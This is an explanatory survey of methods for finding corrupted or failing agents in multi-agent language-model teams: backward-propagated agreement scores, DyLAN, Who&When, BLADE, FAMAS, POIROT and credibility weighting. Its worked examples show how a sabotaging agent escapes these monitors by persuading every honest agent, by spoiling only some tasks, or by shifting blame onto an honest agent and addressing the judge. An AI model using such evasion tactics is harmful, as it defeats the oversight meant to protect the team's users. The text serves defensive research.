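Suppose B is right, agents 1 to 4 answer B throughout, and the attacker, agent 5, argues for C without convincing anyone. The team answers B, so in the last round the honest agents score +1 and agent 5 scores −1. In the suggestion round, agent 1 wrote to three agents that agreed with it and had scores of +1. It also wrote to agent 5, which disagreed and had a score of −1, so its disagreement counts as −1 × −1 = +1. Agent 1 therefore scores +1 for that round. All four agents that received agent 5's suggestions rejected them, so agent 5 scores −1. The first round gives the same scores.

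The totals are +1 for each honest agent and −1 for the attacker. The attacker's total differs from every other agent's by 2, so its deviation is 2.0. Each honest agent's total matches three others and differs from the attacker's by 2, so its deviation is the average, 0.5. The method flags only the attacker.

Now suppose the attacker converts all four honest agents in the last round. Every agent then answers C and scores +1 for that round. In the suggestion round, the honest agents were still recommending B. All their recipients went on to answer C, so those suggestions score −1, while the attacker's score +1. In the first round, the honest agents again score −1 and the attacker +1. The attacker's overall score is +1, and each honest agent's is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −1/3. The deviation is 1.33, which is below the threshold, so the attacker escapes detection.

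The attacker's deviation falls steadily as it persuades more agents:

| Honest agents converted in the last round | Team's answer | Attacker's total | Attacker's deviation | Highest deviation of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | −1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | B | −1 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | C | +1 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | C | +1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | C | +1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The method catches an attacker who wins narrowly and barely catches one who converts three of the four honest agents, but it misses one who convinces all four. It would miss that attacker by a wider margin if the honest agents had started to give way earlier. Suppose each of them endorsed the attacker's first answer when reviewing it, as well as the other honest agents' answers. The attacker's total would then be 0.5 and theirs about −0.04, a deviation of only 0.54.

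The formula never uses the right answer, so it gives a lone dissenter the same score as a failed attacker. If four honest agents all make the same mistake and the fifth sticks to the right answer, the four get +1 and the fifth gets −1, and the method then silences the fifth.

The first section's example falls between these cases. In it, the attacker persuades agents 2 and 3, and agent 4 makes the same error by itself. If we add a suggestion round in which every agent still defends its first answer, the deviations are 1.33 for agent 1, 0.83 for agents 2 and 3, and 1.17 for agents 4 and 5. The method flags no agent, and the closest to the threshold is agent 1, which was right throughout. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would catch the attacker in the case where it converts all four agents, but in this example it would flag only agent 1.

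A failed attack can also go unnoticed if an honest agent makes a different mistake. Say agents 1 to 3 answer B, agent 4 wrongly answers A, and the attacker argues for D. Agent 4 and the attacker disagree with each other as well as with the majority. Since disagreement from a low scorer counts in an agent's favour, each gets some credit from the other. Both end with a deviation of 1.22, and neither is flagged. If agent 4 had also chosen D, both would have reached exactly 1.5, and the method would have flagged an honest agent along with the attacker.

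Wu and colleagues also test a hierarchical team, in which five respondents answer, two advisors review their answers, and the respondents answer again. A corrupted advisor that persuades nobody has a deviation of 2.0, as in the flat team. One that persuades all five respondents has a deviation of 1.17, the same as the honest advisor whose suggestions they all ignored.

### Agreement in place of influence

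When there are only two answers, everyone is consistent within a round, and the judge gives no zeros, an agent's score for a round is +1 if it backed the team's eventual answer in that round and −1 if it didn't. This holds in the last round by definition. In the round before, a supporter of the eventual answer gets +1 × +1 from other supporters and −1 × −1 from opponents, so it always averages +1. An opponent always averages −1. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

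In such a debate, the total therefore depends only on how often an agent backed the winning answer, not on who persuaded whom. In the first section's example, agent 5's suggestion changed agent 2's answer, while agent 4 already backed C when it received the same advice. Both arrows still get +1. Agent 4 ends with the same total as the attacker, although it may not have persuaded anyone.

The judge's prompt makes this hard to avoid, since it calls the judge a "sentiment analyzer" and asks only about agreement. The judge seems to recognise agreement well. On 50 sampled exchanges, its marks matched those of human annotators, who used the same scale, in 98% of cases with GPT-4o and 96% with DeepSeek-V3. Showing that agreement tracks influence would require removing messages and checking whether the receivers still gave the same answers.

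Agreement can still be a useful clue. An attacker has to push an answer that the honest agents would not have chosen, so the attacker stands out while they resist. The method depends on the honest agents resisting long enough for the recorded messages to show the disagreement.

### Results on exam questions

The main tests use algebra, mathematics, chemistry, computer science and security questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The earlier version of the paper reports 100 questions per subject. In the default attack, one agent argues for a wrong answer. The table also shows how often G-Safeguard identified the attacker. This competing defence trains a classifier to label agents as attacked or benign from their messages and the links around them.

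| Model | Team | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with the defence | Detection rate | G-Safeguard's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flat | 88.4% | 76.3% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | Hierarchical | 88.7% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Flat | 90% | 78% | 88% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hierarchical | 89% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 89% |

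The defence recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack in every row. In the flat GPT-4o team, it leads G-Safeguard in detection by 2.4 points, which is a small margin because a rate near 90% on about 500 questions has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points. The lead is clearer in the hierarchical teams. In the hierarchical GPT-4o team, this defence reached 87.5% accuracy, while the other four reached between 81.2% and 85.5%. Those four included one that tells every agent to challenge the others and one that adds an inspector to correct messages in transit.

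These detection rates are consistent with the worked case in which the attacker escapes. The attack lowered the flat GPT-4o team's accuracy by about 12 points, so on most questions it failed to change the result, and failed attacks are the easiest to detect. The paper gives a single rate for all attacked runs. A separate rate for runs in which the attack succeeded would be more informative, because those runs most need a defence. Wu and colleagues say that when the method identifies the wrong agent, it tends to be one that the attack has badly misled, and that silencing that agent still helps.

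The paper also reports no false alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the accuracy of teams that nobody attacked. In a separate set of tests, the defence changed this from 90% to 89% in the flat team and from 87% to 89% in the hierarchical one. So even if the defence often silences honest agents when there is no attack, this rarely makes the team's answer wrong. That is plausible, because an agent that disagrees with all the others on an exam question is usually wrong. The defence could do much more damage on questions where the majority is often wrong.

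The method also worked on three sets of open-ended tasks: general instructions, summaries of chats, and medical questions. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, which the paper converts to percentages. The attack cut the flat GPT-4o team's grade from 98.8% to 86.8%, and the defence restored it to 98.4%. Detection was 94% in the flat team and 95% in the hierarchical one, and lowest on the summaries.

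GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024. Newer models might resist a false argument for longer, which would make the attacker easier to find, but an attacker running on a newer model might also argue better. The worked cases suggest that the outcome depends on which effect is larger, which the published tests cannot show.

### Changing teams and the cost in time

Wu and colleagues then gradually changed who could send messages to whom during the test, switched between kinds of attack, and changed which agents they attacked. The backward calculation needs no adjustment because it runs on whatever arrows the log contains. Its detection rate was 92% in the flat team and 94% in the hierarchical one, about the same as with fixed links. G-Safeguard's rate fell from 87% to 84% in the flat team and from 88% to 83% in the hierarchical one. Its classifier learns from particular graphs, and retraining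 it for each new one takes a lot of computation.

Answer accuracy in these changing teams averaged 88% and 85% with the defence, and about 78% in both without it. These averages include some runs without an attack. Detection rates also varied with the type of attack, but stayed high in most tests with one corrupted agent.

Marking the messages takes little time. The flat team took 1.78 minutes per question without the defence and 1.94 with it, an increase of 9.0%. The increase was 10.6% in the hierarchical team. A leave-one-out test on five agents would require five more runs of the team. The number of arrows grows quickly in a fully connected team, reaching 360 with ten agents and five rounds, but the agents also write more. A flat team of that size took 7.76 minutes per question without the defence and 8.18 with it.

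### What the backward pass adds

To test whether the backward pass helps, Wu and colleagues compared the full method with a simpler version that averages the marks on each agent's outgoing messages and accuses the agent with the lowest average. Across five kinds of attack, the simpler version detected 86% of attackers in the flat team and 85% in the hierarchical one, compared with 92% and 93% for the full method. The simpler version also lowered answer accuracy by about 3 points. They attribute this to the raw marks, which reflect only an agent's immediate neighbours, whereas the backward pass takes in the agent's effect on the whole system.

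The two methods differ in more than the backward pass, however. The full method flags outliers in both directions, while the simpler one always picks the agent with the lowest score, even when no agent is corrupted. The simpler method is also poor at finding an attacker who succeeds. When the attacker converts all four honest agents in the last round, its raw marks average 0 and theirs average −0.25, so the simpler method picks an honest agent.

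The worked cases suggest a simpler baseline for debates between two answers. It would give each agent +1 for every round in which it supported the winning answer and −1 for every other round, then average these scores over the rounds. Applying the same formula and 1.5 threshold to those averages would flag the same agents without the 40 marks or the backward pass. The backward pass can only make a difference when there are three or more answers, neutral messages or inconsistent agents. The published ablation does not show whether it helps or hurts in those cases, or by how much, and in the example with three different answers it helped the attacker.

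### Peer ratings passed backwards

Passing scores back through a network of agents predates this defence. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it to choose the members of a team. Its system, DyLAN, runs a trial with a large group of candidates, calculates an "Agent Importance Score" for each, and keeps those with the highest scores.

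DyLAN has no outside judge. Each agent adds a line to its answer that rates the other agents' previous answers from 1 to 5. The system rescales each agent's ratings so that they add up to 1. On reasoning tasks, it then divides one unit of importance equally among the agents whose last answers agree with the result, and passes it back:

Importance(*i*, *t*) = the sum, over every agent *j* that read *i*'s answer, of Importance(*j*, *t* + 1) × *j*'s rating of *i*

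An agent's final score is the sum of its importance over all rounds. The agents' importance in each round adds up to 1, so one agent's importance can rise only if another's falls. No agent can have a negative score.

This makes a large difference when one of the agents is corrupted. Take the five-agent team again, and suppose that agents give a 5 to answers they agree with and a 1 to the rest. If the attack fails, each of the four honest agents has an importance of 0.25 in the last round, and the attacker has none. The honest agents' ratings then give the attacker 0.06 in the round before and each honest agent about 0.23. The attacker's own ratings don't affect these scores, because it has no importance to pass back. DyLAN would correctly rank the attacker last.

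If the attacker converts everyone in the last round, all five agents begin with 0.2. The converted agents now rate the attacker's earlier answer highly and their own side's poorly. In the round before, the attacker gets 0.5 and each honest agent 0.125. DyLAN would keep the attacker as its best member, and if it had to shrink the team, it would drop honest agents to do so. Backward Propagation Detection at least treats a score far above the rest as grounds for suspicion. (These figures, too, are illustrations and not results from the paper.)

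Liu and colleagues tested the score as a way of choosing teams, but not as a way of finding attackers. It chose teams well with GPT-3.5, a model of that time. On five MMLU subjects, cutting seven candidates to the four with the highest importance scores raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%. Choosing four at random gave 64.8%, and having GPT-4 choose from the role descriptions gave 66.7%. On a set of 164 programming problems, using the scores to cut twelve candidates to eight raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.9%, while random choice lowered it slightly. Scores from a trial on only 10% of the data produced almost the same results.

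Some of these gains were measured on few questions. The largest was in college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. All the figures for that subject are multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty questions. The team selected for it consisted of an economist, a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician. The "Doctor" agent scored higher in high-school computer science than in any other subject. All these agents ran on the same model with different role prompts, so the score may reflect differences that have little to do with expertise.

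Liu and colleagues recognise that their method can fail when most of the agents are unsuited to the task. They suggest replacing low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, or bringing in agents that run on stronger models. Copying would be a bad response to a successful attack, because the attacker would have the highest score.

### Tracing statements instead of opinions

Semantic cooperative games, the framework behind Jiang and colleagues' single-run Shapley values, also works backwards from the result. It follows the content of messages and ignores whether agents approve of each other. A language model traces each point in the answer back to its sources and labels each statement along the way as new, carried over from an earlier message, or derived from one or more earlier statements. The framework attributes each step to the agent that performed it.

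One of their medical examples shows how the credit works. Agent A extracts a patient's details and symptoms from the record. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and to halve the dose of a blood thinner. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 marks and the prescription 20.

Either A and B together or C alone could have produced the diagnosis. The method represents this as *ab* + *c* − *abc*, where each letter is 1 if the agent is present and 0 if it is absent. Subtracting *abc* avoids counting the diagnosis twice when all three are present. The method then splits each term's weight equally among the agents in it. A and B each get 10 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1.67, and C gets 10 × (1 − 1/3) = 6.67. The prescription needs A, B and D, because only B worked out the dose and B relied on A's details, so these three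 get 6.67 each. In total, A and B have 8.33 marks each, and C and D have 6.67 each.

C gets credit for the diagnosis even though the team could have reached it without C. Leave-one-out would give C no credit. The same property could help find corrupted agents, because two agents that supply the same false claim would share responsibility for it, whereas removal tests might assign none to either.

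Jiang and colleagues tested the links in a way that Backward Propagation Detection does not. They picked one link from each of 160 recorded runs and replayed the receiving agent with every trace of the source statements deleted from its input. As a control, they also replayed it with the input reworded but its meaning unchanged. The target statement appeared in 96% of replays with the original input, 96% with the reworded input, and 2% with the source removed. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed.

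This is good evidence that the links reflect real dependence, with two qualifications. The test covered only links the model had found, so it could not count those it had missed. The tasks also involved specific content, such as figures from a table or details of a patient, which an agent is unlikely to produce without the source. An agent choosing among four options, however, can pick C for many reasons, so removing the attacker's argument from a vote might leave the answer unchanged even when the argument had been persuasive.

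The choice of tracing model affects the links much more than the agents' ranking. The researchers compared four other models with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 runs. For three of the four, at most about 10% of the links found by either model were found by both, mainly because some models split reasoning into finer steps than others. The rank correlation of the agents' final scores was still between 0.82 and 0.96. Stable rankings matter more than stable links for a defence that has to name an agent. However, the size of each score also varied between models, which would affect a defence that uses a fixed threshold.

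The method's correlation with exact Shapley values fell from 0.814 with three agents to 0.665 with four. The main comparison also excluded marking points on which the judge's repeated judgments differed, though a defence would have to deal with them. In a sample of 206 points, three repeated judgments split two to one for at least one possible team on 22% of the points.

The errors Jiang and colleagues describe are a particular concern for finding corrupted agents. In one case, agents A and B both identified a skin infection, but the method credited only A, because B had stated as fact what the marking scheme required as a possibility. Two other cases involved penalties. In one, the marking scheme deducted 9 points for failing to oppose cannabinoid patches clearly. All three agents had failed to do so, but the method put the whole penalty on agent B, which had called the patches a last resort.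 In the other, no agent had given the required unconditional advice to seek immediate care, but the method treated two of them as having given it. A corrupted agent's harm would often show up as such penalties, where the method has to work out which agents are responsible for something the answer got wrong or left out.

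## Reading the log to name the agent and step that caused a failure

The simplest methods of failure attribution give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which agent and step caused the failure. This takes far less computation than removing each agent in turn and re-running the team, and it produces a single answer instead of a score for every agent.

### The decisive error

Much of this research uses a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. The steps before it stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the change. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. With *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, the mistake at step *t* is decisive if

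*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors. In that case, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the first section's example, C wins the five-agent vote by four to one. If agent 5 had argued for B, agents 2 and 3 would have stayed with B, and B would have won. Correcting agent 4, or the final vote of only one of agents 2 and 3, would still leave C with three votes. Agent 5's argument is therefore the only decisive error.

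The earliest-error rule can also select an honest agent. In the variant where agents 2 and 3 give way only when two peers answer C, correcting either agent 4 or agent 5 would make the final answer correct. If the agents speak in turn, agent 4 speaks before agent 5, so the rule selects agent 4.

### Who&When and the first results

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program designed 126 of these systems, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. These logs have between 5 and 130 steps.

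Three experts divided up the logs and named one responsible agent and one step in each, with a reason. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed. Each then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total. The experts did not re-run any task with the step corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened if it had been.

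The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. These are the results when the model did not have the right answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, program-designed teams | Step, program-designed teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
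|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On the short logs, all three methods correctly named the step less often than random choice did. The paper's headline figures are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, averaged over both kinds of team and over tests with and without the right answer. The agent figure comes from the method that reads the whole log, and the step figure comes from the method that goes step by step.

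Longer logs were harder, and accuracy for the exact step was close to zero in logs with more than about 90 steps. A near miss can still help a developer, and reading the whole log located the error to within five steps in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o.

The verdicts were more useful when combined. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly picked the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. This suggests that totals might reveal an attacker who controls the same agent across many tasks, even when single verdicts are unreliable. But combining verdicts only helps if the judge's errors are fairly random, and some judges repeatedly blame the same innocent agent.

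### Comparing many runs of the same task

Spectrum analysis comes from software testing, where a piece of code is suspect if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Its method, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times and looks for actions that tend to occur in failed runs.

In one example, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a paper from the University of Leicester. It searched with poor wording, got the wrong results, and made much the same search again 18 steps later. A judge model that read the log named a file-reading step as the cause, where the words "Error" and "file not found" stood out. Four more runs suggested that the search was the cause, because two repeated it and failed, while the other two searched differently and succeeded.

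The same action can have different wording in different logs. FAMAS therefore has a language model turn each log into a list of triples, each with an agent, an action and the resulting state, and then group the triples that mean the same thing. It then scores each group. If *F* is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *S* is the number of successful ones, the core of the score is

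½ × [ *F* ÷ (all failed runs) + *F* ÷ (*F* + *S*) ]

The first part is high if most failures contain the action, and the second is high if most runs with the action fail. Suppose 14 of 21 runs fail, and a bad search occurs in 12 of the failures and two of the successes. Both parts are 12/14, so the search scores 0.86. An opening plan that occurs in every run scores nearly as high, at ½ × (1 + 14/21) = 0.83. If all 21 runs failed, the plan would score 1 and the search would score less.

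FAMAS adjusts this core score to favour actions that the agent uses in many of its runs and actions that make up a large share of what it does. Together, these two adjustments can multiply the score by at most 4. A third adjustment favours actions that recur within the failed run. With the default setting, the published formula multiplies the score by 1 for an action that occurs once and by about 7.6 for one that occurs twice. This works well in the fish-bag case, but if a corrupted agent does all its damage in one message, that message would usually rank below a harmless action that the team repeats.

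On Who&When, FAMAS named the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.4%. The best figures for GPT-4o reading the log were 54.6% and 19.7%, even when it was given the right answer to the task. The action figures are not quite comparable, because FAMAS can group several similar steps into one action, which makes the right action somewhat easier to identify. FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, and it needs a way to tell which of the new runs succeeded.

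### Changing one step and running again

DoVer, a debugging system for multi-agent teams, carries out the experiment described in the definition of a decisive error. It forms a hypothesis about the cause, changes the suspected step, and re-runs the task to see whether the change helps. A judge that only predicts how the corrected run would go may be too optimistic, as judges were when they predicted how a team would do without one of its agents.

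One successful re-run is weak evidence, because a team may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Two of the four extra runs in the fish-bag example did. If a task succeeds half the time without any change, three successes in a row after a correction would happen by luck one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. A fair test would also restart the run several times from the same step with the original message, and compare the two success rates.

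The choice of correction also affects which agent gets blamed. Suppose agent 3 reviews the others' answers, makes no mistake, and changes no one's mind. If the tester replaces its review with a proof that B is right, the team may well succeed, even though agent 3 did nothing wrong. The correction should repair the suspected mistake without giving the team other help. This can be difficult when the mistake was a failure to find something.

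Despite these problems, re-running the task can show that a verdict is wrong, whereas reading the log again only gives another opinion. Re-running also takes less compute than a full set of leave-one-out tests when there are only one or two suspects.

### Auditing what each agent received and how it used it

A false claim can pass through several agents before it reaches the answer, and the log may show all of them stating it. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. A record of which agents used whose information would connect these steps but wouldn't show where the error began.

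Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, deal with this by checking individual handoffs, meaning cases where one step uses information from an earlier one. Their method uses Jev, a model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option, and has three stages:

1. For each step in the log, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 0.3.
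2. For each step, BLADE selects up to two of the likeliest sources, and Jev judges how the step used them. It may have used a source faithfully, introduced an error (by misreading the source, for example, or accepting it without checking), passed on an existing error, or repaired one.
3. Jev reads the whole log again together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one that the audit did not flag.

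The third stage is necessary because a flagged mistake may have done no harm, or another agent may have corrected it later.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a newer collection, Who&When Pro, which contains deliberately inserted errors. They tested how much each stage helped in four of the five sets of runs. Using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Adding the audit findings raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets. Accuracy fell when they attached the same findings to the wrong pairs of steps, so the benefit depended on the information about particular handoffs.

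The audit worked much better on inserted errors than on natural ones. When it flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, but only 11.9% of the time in the original Who&When. Natural failures often contain many mistakes, most of which are not decisive.

### The latest results

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, report high scores for identifying both the agent and the step. ASCon is a model trained specifically for failure attribution, and it represents the log as a graph of steps and a graph of agents. They used two datasets, but only TracerTraj has labels for steps. An automated process produced those labels, partly by inserting faults and partly by replaying runs with changes.

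| Source | Dataset | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Who&When, program-designed teams | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, program-designed teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Ge and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Jiang, Ran and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

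Figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. All the figures above 80% come from data with inserted faults, where the error may be easier to recognise. On the 58 Magentic-One failures that occurred naturally, BLADE named the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from the model and how it is prompted. When Jev read the whole log without any audit, it found the right step in 50.0% of runs by program-designed teams, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025. BLADE's extra stages raised this to 54.0%. In the natural Magentic-One runs, they raised accuracy from 24.1% to 31.0%, a difference of only four logs. Jev also reached 31.0% on those runs by repeatedly halving the log, one of the original three methods.

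Some of these datasets also contain accidental clues. Magentic-One keeps a record of every instruction it gives. In 636 of 811 runs in Who&When Pro, the step with the inserted error was the only one that differed from this record. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing any method. A model that learned to use such a clue would score well on the benchmark but would be of little use in a real system where an attacker had also altered the record.

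### More than one culprit

All these scores rely on the assumption that each failure has one right attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench to test this. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

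Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a good strategy. One may think an agent should have searched the web first and treat its decision to write code as the mistake, while another may accept the decision and blame an error in the code. Some of the disagreement could also come from one expert being stricter or less careful than another. Even so, it is hard to defend counting a verdict as wrong only because it differs from one agreed label.

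MP-Bench instead ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with a ranking built from several of a language model's answers. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on logs from program-designed teams and 0.44 on those from Magentic-One, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its single labels, not from weakness in the models. The labels probably explain part of the gap, but Jev did far better than GPT-4o against the same ones. Combining models from different companies also improved the ranking, which suggests that a defence should use more than one judge.

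A failure may also have several culprits because several things went wrong. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the BLAME benchmark partly to test this. Half of the benchmark simulates a children's rehabilitation clinic, where a fault can come from three agents, a walking robot, the patient, a parent or the communication channels. The researchers inserted five kinds of fault one at a time, in nine pairs, and all together. A verdict counted as correct only if it named exactly the right components.

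The POIROT method has the agents find the fault themselves. Each agent reviews its own conduct and the others', reads everyone's reviews, questions its peers, and then votes in private for the components it suspects. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this identified 68% of the single faults but only 29% of the combined ones. A single judge using the same model identified 32% and 10%. The comparison favours POIROT because it returns as many top-scoring components as there are true faults, a number that would not be available to a real defence, while the judge has to decide how many to name.

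POIROT was more accurate when its agents did not talk to each other. Removing the shared reviews and questioning raised its accuracy in the clinic from 42.0% to 63.3% over all faults, single and combined. This version must have identified at least 45% of the combined faults, even if it identified all the single ones.

The other half of BLAME, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, shows why. One agent, the Fundamentals Analyst, had a strange but harmless problem in its data, which most of the others noticed. When the agents voted independently, the committee was right 85.3% of the time. Once they had read each other's reviews, many added this analyst to their votes, and accuracy fell to 36.3%. The single judge, using GPT-OSS 120B, made a similar mistake, naming the same analyst in 68 of 85 runs where another component was at fault.

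### Failures with no decisive step

Diffuse causation means that several actions, each reasonable by itself, combine to cause harm. Suppose five agents pass a cost estimate along a chain, and each lowers it by 4%, which is within the normal margin for rounding. The final figure is 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.815 of the true cost, or 18.5% too low. If the client can tolerate an error of at most 10%, the estimate has failed.

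Undoing one agent's cut leaves the estimate 15.1% too low, and undoing two leaves it 11.5% too low. The error falls below 10% only when three cuts are undone, so no single step is decisive. Leave-one-out tests would give each of the five cuts a score of 0, while the Shapley value would assign each a fifth of the blame. The equal split is a fair account of what happened, but it gives no reason to remove any particular agent.

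In this case, the result also depends on an ambiguity in Zhang and colleagues' definition. They say that after a correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In the calculation above, the other agents keep trimming as before. But if the wording means that every later action also becomes correct, correcting the first agent removes all five cuts, and the first agent's cut becomes the decisive error only because it came first.

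Combined faults of the kind in BLAME differ from diffuse causation because each inserted fault is itself a mistake that a careful reader could recognise. In diffuse causation, an auditor could approve every handoff and the result would still be wrong. *VerifyMAS* partly addresses failures that span several agents. It checks the whole run for each error type on a list before identifying the agents responsible, which can reveal contradictions between agents that reviewing each one separately would miss. But it still ends by naming agents, and in the cost example the problem is that no rule covers the chain as a whole.

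### When the attacker writes part of the log

These methods can help find a corrupted agent, since an attacker's false claim can be a decisive error like any other. BLADE distinguishes introducing an error from passing it on, which is particularly useful here because agents that repeat a false claim may look as guilty as the one that invented it. But most of this research deals with honest mistakes, while an attacker has a reason to write messages that mislead whoever reads the log.

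In one BLAME fault that is close to sabotage, the Bull Researcher appears to do its job of arguing for investment while undermining the case. The full POIROT protocol identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. The trading-firm faults that POIROT found most easily included an invented corporate scandal, which other agents had a better chance of noticing.

An attacker could also shift suspicion to another agent. The trading agents blamed the Fundamentals Analyst because of a harmless oddity that nobody had planted, and a judge in the fish-bag case blamed a file error for similar reasons. A corrupted agent could cause such an oddity in an honest agent's work, accuse that agent directly, or write text addressed to the judge. The same problem affects judges that assign credibility scores.

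Auditing handoffs can also fail when the attacker plants a false document. If an honest agent reports the document's contents accurately, the audit may find nothing wrong, because the agent used its source faithfully. Or it may flag the agent for not checking the document, which blames the victim. The final diagnosis could still pick the step where the document entered the log, but there would be no finding against the document itself, because BLADE attaches findings only to agents' decisions.

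A tester who re-runs the task with a change is harder to deceive, because the result does not depend on how convincing the log is. But correcting one step may not be enough, because a corrupted agent can make the same false argument on its next turn, whereas an honest agent will usually carry on correctly once its mistake is corrected. In the five-agent team, a tester who replaces only agent 5's first message may find that the team still fails, and wrongly clear agent 5. To test for an attacker, the tester has to replace everything the suspected agent writes from that point on.

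## Learning how far to trust each agent over many tasks

One task gives a defence little evidence about an agent, because honest agents also make mistakes and sometimes persuade other agents to accept them. If the same agents work together over many tasks, the defence can also use their record. It keeps a credibility score for each agent, a running weight that rises when the agent contributes to good results and falls when it contributes to bad ones.

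### How credibility scoring works

In the system that Ebrahimi and colleagues built, every agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. Each task then has four steps:

1. The agents answer, exchange messages and may revise their answers. The system combines the final answers, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility. It either hands the answers and scores to a coordinating model, or converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, takes the weighted average, and picks the answer closest to it.
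2. A judge model grades the team's answer with a reward between −1 and 1.
3. The system estimates how much each agent contributed, with the contributions adding up to 1. If the agents didn't communicate, it uses Shapley values. Otherwise, the judge reads the whole log and divides up the responsibility.
4. The system updates each agent's score:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

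The learning rate controls how much a single task can change an agent's score. The agents never see the contribution figures, which makes it harder for them to manipulate the scoring.

The whole team receives the same reward, so only differences in contribution can separate one agent's score from another's. If the judge assigned each of five agents a contribution of 0.2 on every task, all five scores would rise and fall together, and no agent would ever get more weight than another.

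### What the update does to an attacker

Suppose every agent starts with a score of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and an attacker has a contribution of 0.3 on every task. That leaves 0.175 for each of four honest agents. The learning rate times the attacker's contribution is 0.06, so each complete failure multiplies the attacker's score by 0.94. After twenty failures, its score is 0.5 × 0.94²⁰, or about 0.15. The honest agents share the penalties and fall to about 0.25. In a weighted vote, the attacker still has 59% of an honest agent's weight.

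Now suppose the attacker spoils every second task and earns the full reward on the rest by doing them properly. Each pair of tasks multiplies the attacker's score by 0.94 × 1.06 = 0.9964, so after 100 tasks it is still about 0.42.

| Attacker's behaviour | Attacker's score | Each honest agent's score | Attacker's weight relative to an honest agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils all of 20 tasks | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
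| Spoils every second task out of 100 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The part-time attacker does well because a large contribution speeds up its recovery as much as its decline. If it contributed only as much as everyone else on the good tasks, its relative weight after 100 tasks would be 0.27 instead of 0.89. If it kept its contribution of 0.3 and spoiled only one task in ten, it would have more than six times the weight of an honest agent. By then the formula would have pushed every score past 1, the intended maximum, so the system would need to rescale them.

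### Contributions with a sign

Shapley values can be negative, so the method for turning them into contributions that add up to 1 matters. Dividing each value by the sum of all the values works, and it also makes the update move in the right direction. If a team with no members has a reward of 0, that sum equals the full team's reward. The update then multiplies each contribution by the same reward, which gives back the original Shapley value.

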